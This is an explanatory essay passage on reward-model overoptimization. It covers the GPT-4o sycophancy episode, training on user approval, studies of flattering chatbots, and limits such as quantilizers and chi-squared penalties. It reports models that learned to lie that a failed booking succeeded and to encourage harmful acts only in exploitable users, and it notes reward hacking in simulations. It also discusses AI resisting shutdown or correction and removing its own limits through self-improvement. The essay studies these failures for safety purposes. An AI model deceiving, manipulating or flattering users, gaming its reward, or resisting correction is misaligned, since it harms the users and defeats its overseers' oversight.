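In most of these language-model experiments, the "true" score came from another trained model, which made it practical to score thousands of answers. But that model can also be wrong. The judge in the story experiment agreed with the Reddit rankings for 79 percent of the human stories it hadn't seen. It is unknown how often it would agree with human readers about the strange stories that appear late in training.

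If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the measured decline will be too small. For example, if both overrate long answers, an AI that learns to ramble will raise both scores even though readers are worse off. Shared mistakes are likely when the gold model trains the proxy and both come from the same model family, as in the 2022 experiments and the study of stories. The gold model could also penalize unusual answers that people would like, which would exaggerate the decline.

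*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* acknowledges that its setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. It mentions an earlier robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without doing so, because the judges couldn't tell the difference. Comparison with a gold model trained on those judgements would not have revealed the problem.

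## What happened when AI systems were optimized for people's approval?

Companies have trained chatbots on the approval of real users, and researchers have run trials of how flattering chatbots affect people. This work involves real people, unlike experiments with gold models, which can't show whether anyone would have been worse off. Approval is a cruder proxy than a learned concept of welfare, because a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked a reply just after reading it, while an AI with a concept of welfare could also consider how the reply will affect them next month.

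### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

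OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A shift in weights can have this effect even if no signal becomes less accurate. Suppose that a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The candid reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, but the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8 if that share falls to 60 percent.

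OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That test relied on thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI was therefore judging the model partly by the same kind of signal it had used to train it, and a model that had learned to please people would probably pass. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

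By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good.

The episode looks mostly like selection for error, because agreement tends to earn a better rating whether or not it makes the reply more useful, and training on ratings therefore favours it. Wang and colleagues class sycophancy with long answers and excessive politeness, surface features that raise a score without improving the answer. Unfamiliar conditions may also have contributed, since encouragement is often good for people in small amounts but may not be when it is constant. OpenAI's account can't show how much each mechanism contributed, because the company changed several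 things at once and did not publish results for different weights on user feedback. It also reported no measurements of how the update affected people's lives.

### More weight on heart reactions

Meta varied the weight given to user approval in training. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three.

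In a test with real users, each version answered at least a million prompts. Compared with the version that gave hearts no weight, the version with the middle weight received 9.7 percent more hearts and the version with the highest weight received 28 percent more. The replies also became more cheerful. In separate offline tests, the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, and the safety score fell by a similar amount for both weights. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the results when it claims that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

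When Han and colleagues optimized a model too hard for heart reactions from users, it began to add repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the reward model had probably learned to associate hearts with goodbyes. This is a small extremal Goodhart effect. In ordinary chats, a warm goodbye often follows a good conversation, but it is no longer a sign of one once the model says goodbye all the time.

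Before this training, the reward model had seemed very accurate. Its average scores for ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave those models hearts. But nobody had trained those models directly for hearts, so the correlation showed only that the proxy worked in its reference distribution.

This is better evidence about optimization pressure than the GPT-4o episode because only one weight changed, but two steps are too few to show the shape of a curve. The helpfulness and safety scores also came from other reward models. The closest the study came to showing a lasting benefit was finding that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot, but people may also return to a chatbot that is bad for them.

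### Training on users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what would happen if some users could be talked into approving of things that hurt them. Testing this on real people would be costly and possibly unethical, so they used language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

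In one set of conversations, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another set, the model played a therapist, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The model learned to encourage them because they rated encouragement highly. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued.

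Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Their descriptions implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and preferred good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. The results were similar when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

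Two percent is enough because the model can treat users differently. If 98 of 100 users approve only of good advice and the other two approve only of harmful encouragement, a model that can tell them apart can get everyone's approval by giving harmful encouragement only to those two.

| What the model does | Approvals from the 98 | Approvals from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 98 | 0 | 98 |
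| Encourages everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 98 | 2 | 100 |

A developer watching the average rating would see it improve slightly, and a survey of randomly chosen users would find almost nobody who had received bad advice. With 2 percent of users exploitable, the trained model also scored about the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks as it had before training, probably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

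Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and both helped only in part. One was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training. This improved the benchmark scores, but the harmful advice continued even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. The other was to use a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking conversations, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, which the filter was less able to recognize as harmful.

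This is the clearest case here of a model exploiting its evaluator. The model didn't need to plan it, because training only sampled replies at random and reinforced those that rated well, much like the neutral search that finds errors in *Goodhart's Curse*. When Williams and colleagues asked one of the trained models to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not be what produces its answer, so this doesn't establish whether the model was pursuing good ratings, as a grader-optimizer would, or had learned a distorted idea of what helps people.

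Optimization pressure increased with each round of training within each experiment, but the researchers did not measure the simulated users' welfare. They also designed the exploitable users to reward harm. The experiments are therefore strong evidence about what training does when such users exist, but they don't show how common such users are.

### Does flattery leave people better off?

In studies with real people, researchers usually set a chatbot's behaviour directly instead of training it on approval. These studies can't show how optimization changes a model, but they can test whether the behaviour people reward is good for them.

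In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their actions.

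After talking to the affirming chatbot, participants rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, this willingness fell by 28 and 21 percent. Yet across all three experiments, participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In letters to the other person, half of the participants in the affirming group apologized or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

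These results fit the kind of selection for error in which the error is correlated with harm, as in the sedative example. The affirmation that raises the rating also makes people less likely to mend a friendship. But the comparison chatbot criticized people, so some of the difference may come from criticism rather than flattery. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

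In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In the longest of their five main studies, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

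People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and helpful than the neutral one, and felt better straight after using it. But the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their interactions with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person from the sycophantic group would have about a 44 percent chance of being more satisfied than a random person from the neutral group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with others and did not differ in emotional well-being.

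The welfare loss was small, and it was measured against a neutral assistant rather than no assistant. Satisfaction with other people was also an exploratory measure, not a main outcome of the study. Another study by the same team, with 1,099 participants, found that a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made people no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with the neutral one. This gives some support to the suspicion that criticism accounted for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

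Most people still chose flattery when they had alternatives. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

### How friendly should a chatbot be?

These experiments compared a few fixed styles. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead varied the strength of one trait in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences. They created five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very warm). Each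 of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people who talked to a warm version became sadder about conversations ending than those who talked to a cold one, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet the warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional health, which combined anxiety, depression and general well-being (estimated difference 0, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, didn't measurably change either.

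Both the ratings and people's attachment to the chatbot peaked at a moderate level of this trait, about +0.5, and fell at +1. A developer who adjusted only this trait to maximize ratings would stop at about +0.5, because people find an extremely warm chatbot off-putting. That level also makes people most attached, without improving their health. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28.

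A developer who used only first-session ratings would also overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later. This is again selection for error, here because the ratings cover only a short time. The study varied the amount of a trait, not optimization pressure, since nobody selected the five versions for their ratings. Training that could change many traits at once might also raise ratings in ways that people would not find off-putting.

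### Engagement on social media

Social media companies have long optimized for people's behaviour by ranking posts according to how likely a user is to like, share or reply to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for users with the most recent posts from accounts they followed, based partly on what those users said about both. The ranking showed users more political posts that expressed anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but might also have strengthened echo chambers.

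An infuriating post can get many replies from people who would rather not have seen it, so selecting for engagement also selects for posts like this. The ranking chose among posts that people had already written, so the effect doesn't depend on strange or extreme content. The study compared engagement ranking with a feed that didn't use it, so it can't show whether stronger ranking would have been worse. What people say they want is also a proxy, though it is probably closer to their welfare than what they click on.

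### Why these failures could be corrected

The failures among real users were moderate. The sycophantic GPT-4o was fully deployed for only a few days, and researchers who measured differences over several weeks found small ones or none. Failures of this size could still matter across hundreds of millions of users, or for someone in a crisis, but they are far less severe than the total loss of value that some of the theorems allow.

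Developers could also reverse these changes, since OpenAI still had the previous version of its model and Meta could choose a lower weight for hearts. But someone at each company had to judge the model by something other than approval. Users of a flattering chatbot may be badly placed to do this, since participants in the experiments trusted it more and wanted to return to it. If a model behaves badly towards only 2 percent of users, the other 98 percent have no problem to report.

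Correction would also be harder if the proxy were the AI's own concept of welfare, because developers would have no separate signal to weaken. They would have to find the error inside the AI or retrain it.

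## Can limiting optimization pressure keep the benefit and avoid the loss?

Developers who can't find the errors in an AI's proxy for welfare may still be able to limit how hard the AI optimizes it. In the railway example, average welfare was highest at moderate optimization pressure, so a well-chosen limit would have kept nearly all the benefit and prevented most of the crashes. But it is hard to choose that limit without knowing where the errors are.

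### Choosing at random from the top 1 percent

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would choose the most profitable strategy it could find. A quantilizer starts from a distribution that people trust, such as the strategies human traders use, ranks these by the proxy U, and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q shrinks it comes closer to maximizing.

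Suppose q = 0.01. The quantilizer makes every plan in the top 1 percent 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, and never picks any other plan. Expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, or 1/q times in general, however much the proxy overrates harmful plans. If human carers' plans cause an average of 0.001 units of harm that the proxy doesn't register, the quantilizer's plans cause an average of at most 0.1.

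The benefit can still be large. If welfare and error are independent and normal with a variance of 1, plans drawn from the top 1 percent have an average welfare of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the highest-scoring of a million plans. Picking the best of 100 plans has a slightly lower average, 1.8, and like drawing from the top 1 percent, it makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Taylor proved that if any plans could be the harmful ones, the lowest limit a method can guarantee on expected harm is the trusted distribution's expected harm times the largest factor by which the method raises any plan's probability.

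The guarantee is useful only if hidden harm is rare in the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that designers may forget to penalize some failures but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. Suppose carers sedate people unnecessarily in one plan out of 200, and all these plans score in the top 1 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then choose unnecessary sedation half the time. If carers did this in only one plan out of a million, the quantilizer would choose it at most one time in 10,000.

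The same limit applies to good plans. If a carer has a one-in-a-billion chance of thinking of the plan that would help most, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of choosing it. It can choose the kind of plan good carers think of on their best days, but it will rarely choose one they would almost never think of.

The limit also weakens quickly if the AI applies it to each step separately. Over five steps with q = 0.01, a sequence of actions could become 10 billion (100⁵) times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions in a world with a finite number of states. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

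### When one mistake is too many

A limit on expected harm is less reassuring if a single mistake would be irreversible. Suppose a trusted person's decision has a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing a permanent catastrophe. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer's decision could have a 1-in-10-million chance. Over a million decisions, this adds up to about 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the trusted person. Over ten million decisions, the quantilizer's risk rises to 63 percent.

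The one-in-a-billion figure would also be hard to confirm, because 95 percent confidence would require records of about 3 billion decisions without a catastrophe. And harm may depend on how many others make the same choice. If a million copies of an AI all sold everything on the same morning, they might crash the market, even though one trader doing so wouldn't.

The guarantee is much stronger against bizarre outcomes. People almost never choose plans that lead to a galaxy full of smiley faces, so even a hundredfold increase leaves such plans extremely unlikely. The guarantee is weakest against disasters that people already cause now and then, such as market crashes and wars.

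### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a related guarantee that depends on how accurate the proxy is. They start from a base policy, an existing way of behaving, and call a proxy "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and obtaining less true reward than the base policy. An agent that does at least as well as the base policy is therefore not reward hacking, even if it falls short of the best attainable outcome.

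In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when the cars behave like human drivers. But a system that maximizes average speed learns to park its cars on the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway moves freely while the drivers behind the parked cars wait indefinitely.

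Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward:

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in U − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

Each gain is measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the optimized agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is the average of q/p − 1 over what the optimized agent does, where q is that agent's probability of doing something and p is the base policy's.

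The theorem follows from splitting U into a part proportional to V and a remainder uncorrelated with V. An optimizer might get its score from the remainder, but a shift of size χ² can raise the remainder's contribution by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any gain in U beyond that must come from V.

We can apply this to a quantilizer that makes a single choice. Suppose that U is normally distributed and r = 0.9.

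| Fraction kept (q) | χ² | Gain in U | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain in V if U and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 1.86 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

The guaranteed gain is highest when the AI keeps about the top fifth. At q = 0.01, the theorem no longer rules out a loss, though a loss may not occur. The correlation would have to be above about 0.96 to guarantee any gain at that level.

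This result is attractive because people only need to know the correlation under ordinary behaviour to use it. But a rare disaster can change the correlation greatly without appearing in a sample. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with U, except that a one-in-a-billion outcome lowers V by a million units and has no effect on U. The true correlation is then about 0.03, but a developer who checked a few thousand cases would almost certainly measure about 0.9.

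### Why chi-squared, and why occupancy?

Laidlaw and colleagues would change the usual KL penalty, which compares only the models' actions, in two ways.

Some methods replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence because it penalizes large increases in the probability of rare behaviour far more heavily. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and original probabilities, whereas chi-squared depends on the ratio itself. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a model raised the chance of an extreme score from one in a billion to 1 in 100. The KL divergence of that change is only 0.15 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

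Laidlaw and colleagues also compare occupancy measures instead of actions. An occupancy measure records how often an agent takes each action in each situation. Small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that when an agent makes a series of decisions, limiting how far its actions differ from the base policy's generally can't guarantee anything about true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, limiting differences in actions is equivalent to limiting differences in occupancy measures.

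They tested these penalties in several simulations and on a chatbot, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
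| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a limit, optimization was disastrous in all four cases. The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11 percent in the pandemic simulation, where the agent controlled lockdowns and the best policy was much better than the base policy. Because the penalty keeps the agent close to existing behaviour, it prevents more of the possible improvement when that behaviour is poor.

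These results also use the best strength for each penalty, which developers can find only by measuring true reward. The chi-squared penalty on occupancy worked over a wider range of strengths, so a developer who had to guess the strength would be less likely to choose a bad one. But nobody can calculate this divergence directly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a second network trained to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. This estimate can also be wrong.

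### Some pressure is better than none, but how much?

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result that they call Goldilocks' Law. The AI starts from the best policies that someone could choose without knowing anything about the world it will act in or about what people value, then reweights them exponentially towards higher proxy scores. If some of the starting policies may really be better than others, some proxy and some amount of pressure will give a higher average V than no optimization. This holds even if the proxy can carry only a tiny amount of information about V.

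The proof builds a proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of V. Because the noise is independent of V, the proxy and V have a positive covariance so, by the rule from the earlier section, welfare rises when the pressure first increases from zero. The theorem therefore shows only that a useful proxy exists. If the errors in a developer's actual proxy are larger for harmful plans, welfare could fall from the start.

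The theorem also doesn't determine where to stop. In the railway example, average welfare at first rises by about 0.042 per unit of pressure, whether the starting probability of a crash is one in a thousand or one in a million. But welfare peaks at a pressure of 16.5 in the first case and about 40 in the second. A developer who measured only the initial rise couldn't tell the two cases apart.

### Changing the proxy along the way

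Developers could keep replacing the proxy before it fails, instead of limiting pressure on a single one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a scheme in which the proxy always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (welfare gained per unit of resources), while the AI holds all the others constant.

Suppose people value happiness, beauty and friendship equally. Each additional unit of an attribute takes twice as many resources as the one before, as in Neth's example, and the total budget is 28.

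| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | Friendship | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| After optimizing happiness + beauty | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3 | 9.64 |
| After optimizing beauty + friendship | 3.32 | 3.17 | 3.17 | 9.66 |

The best possible total is 9.67, and each further round brings the total closer to it. Each proxy omits something important, but the AI can't sacrifice anything it has to hold constant.

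Neth objects that the scheme requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true welfare, and people use proxies because they can't do this. The proof that the scheme reaches the best state also relies on the disputed compactness condition.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach, "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the AI optimize it, and stop when welfare starts to fall. Then they try to build a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether welfare is rising or falling, not how good anything is. The approach doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since welfare may fall immediately.

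Stopping the AI when welfare falls can fail if people notice the decline too late. In the earlier example with happiness and beauty, people who learned about each change two steps late would see the first decline only when welfare had reached its lowest point, 4.25. Neth adds that people must work out why welfare is falling, since a natural disaster or a hostile group could be responsible while the AI is helping. Stopping also doesn't help once an irreversible loss has occurred. The early-stopping rule from the reinforcement-learning experiments doesn't require people to monitor welfare, but it does require a limit on how wrong the proxy could be.

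### Several proxies, and questions to people

An AI can also judge each plan by several proxies and count only the lowest score. Suppose it scores plans for the old person by her sleep, her answers about how she feels, and her visits from friends. A sedative scores 9, 9 and 1, and regular phone calls score 6 on all three. The sedative has the higher average, but its lowest score is 1, so the AI chooses the calls.

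This caution also excludes good plans. A week at her sister's house might score badly because she sleeps poorly in a strange bed. Neth points out that a set of proxies can still omit something that matters. If none of the three measures pain, the AI may choose a plan that leaves her in pain. Proxies that developers train on the same judgements may also share mistakes, in which case adding more helps little.

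Marklund and colleagues think an AI that keeps learning what people want while it acts is more promising. People could comment on its actions, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its surroundings. Their results about catastrophe apply only to a proxy fixed in advance, so they don't cover such an AI. But the researchers leave open when continued learning would prevent a catastrophe. An AI that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, and comments on what it has done come too late if the harm is permanent. In the earlier simulations of repeated retraining, each new round also helped less than the one before.

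### What people must see, and what the AI must accept

| Method | What people need to know or observe | Must the AI accept correction as it runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing | How often the trusted distribution causes hidden harm | No |
| Chi-squared penalty | True welfare in ordinary situations, including rare disasters | No |
| Updating by sensitivity | Every attribute and its effect on welfare | Yes, each new proxy |
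| Chill optimization | Whether welfare is rising or falling, and why | Yes, including being switched off |
| Lowest of several proxies | That at least one proxy registers each serious harm | No |
| Continued learning | What the AI does or plans, early enough to object | Yes |

The methods that require the least foresight from people also depend most on the AI's cooperation. An AI that maximizes its current proxy would expect to score lower on it after people switch the AI off or give it a new one, so it has a reason to resist. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting an AI to accept being switched off is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

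Cross and colleagues suggest that quantilizers could also be easier to redirect than maximizers, which might try to get around a correction. One reason is the 1/q limit. If trusted people would resist a correction in one case out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in at most one out of 10,000. This works only if the distribution comes from people who accept being overruled.

### Will the limits last?

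Even a good limit on optimization pressure helps only while it stays in place. Neth expects the pressure to increase as developers use more computing power, and Cross and colleagues worry that an AI could increase it through repeated self-improvement, perhaps without warning.

Competition gives developers a reason to loosen the limits, because customers would notice better scores long before they noticed a weaker guarantee against harm. Suppose a company lowers q from 0.01 to 0.0001. If scores are normally distributed, its product's average lead over the trusted distribution's mean score grows by nearly half. Expected harm could then be as much as 10,000 times that of the trusted distribution, up from 100 times.

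One reply is that too much optimization pressure makes a worse product. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, every agent without a limit did worse than the base policy, and nobody would buy a medical device that performed like the glucose controller without a limit. The prospect of losing sales should restrain companies when customers can see the harm and suffer it themselves. It does little when the harm falls on others, as in a market crash, or when customers enjoy what harms them, as with flattery. In those cases, a limit would probably have to apply to all competitors at once.

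Better proxies would also allow more optimization pressure, since the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derive weakens as the correlation rises. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, their theorem guarantees a gain of about 1.3 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.99, but guarantees nothing at 0.9.

Self-improvement is a harder objection to answer. Turner's reply is that an AI won't improve itself in ways that defeat its own aims, but this doesn't help if the AI's only aim is a high proxy score, because an outside limit is an obstacle to that aim. A quantilizer might also choose a plan that removes its limit, even though it doesn't search for one. Human programmers often solve problems by writing an optimizer. If one in 500 plans in the trusted distribution does this, and those plans score well, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could hand its task to an unrestricted optimizer up to 20 percent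 of the time. Developers would have to recognize such plans and remove them from the distribution.

The limit can also disappear gradually if each AI's behaviour becomes the trusted distribution for the next. With q = 0.01, a harmful plan could be 10,000 times as likely as it was among people after two generations, and 10 billion times as likely after five. To prevent this, people would have to measure the hidden harm in each new generation's behaviour before trusting that behaviour, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skip that step.
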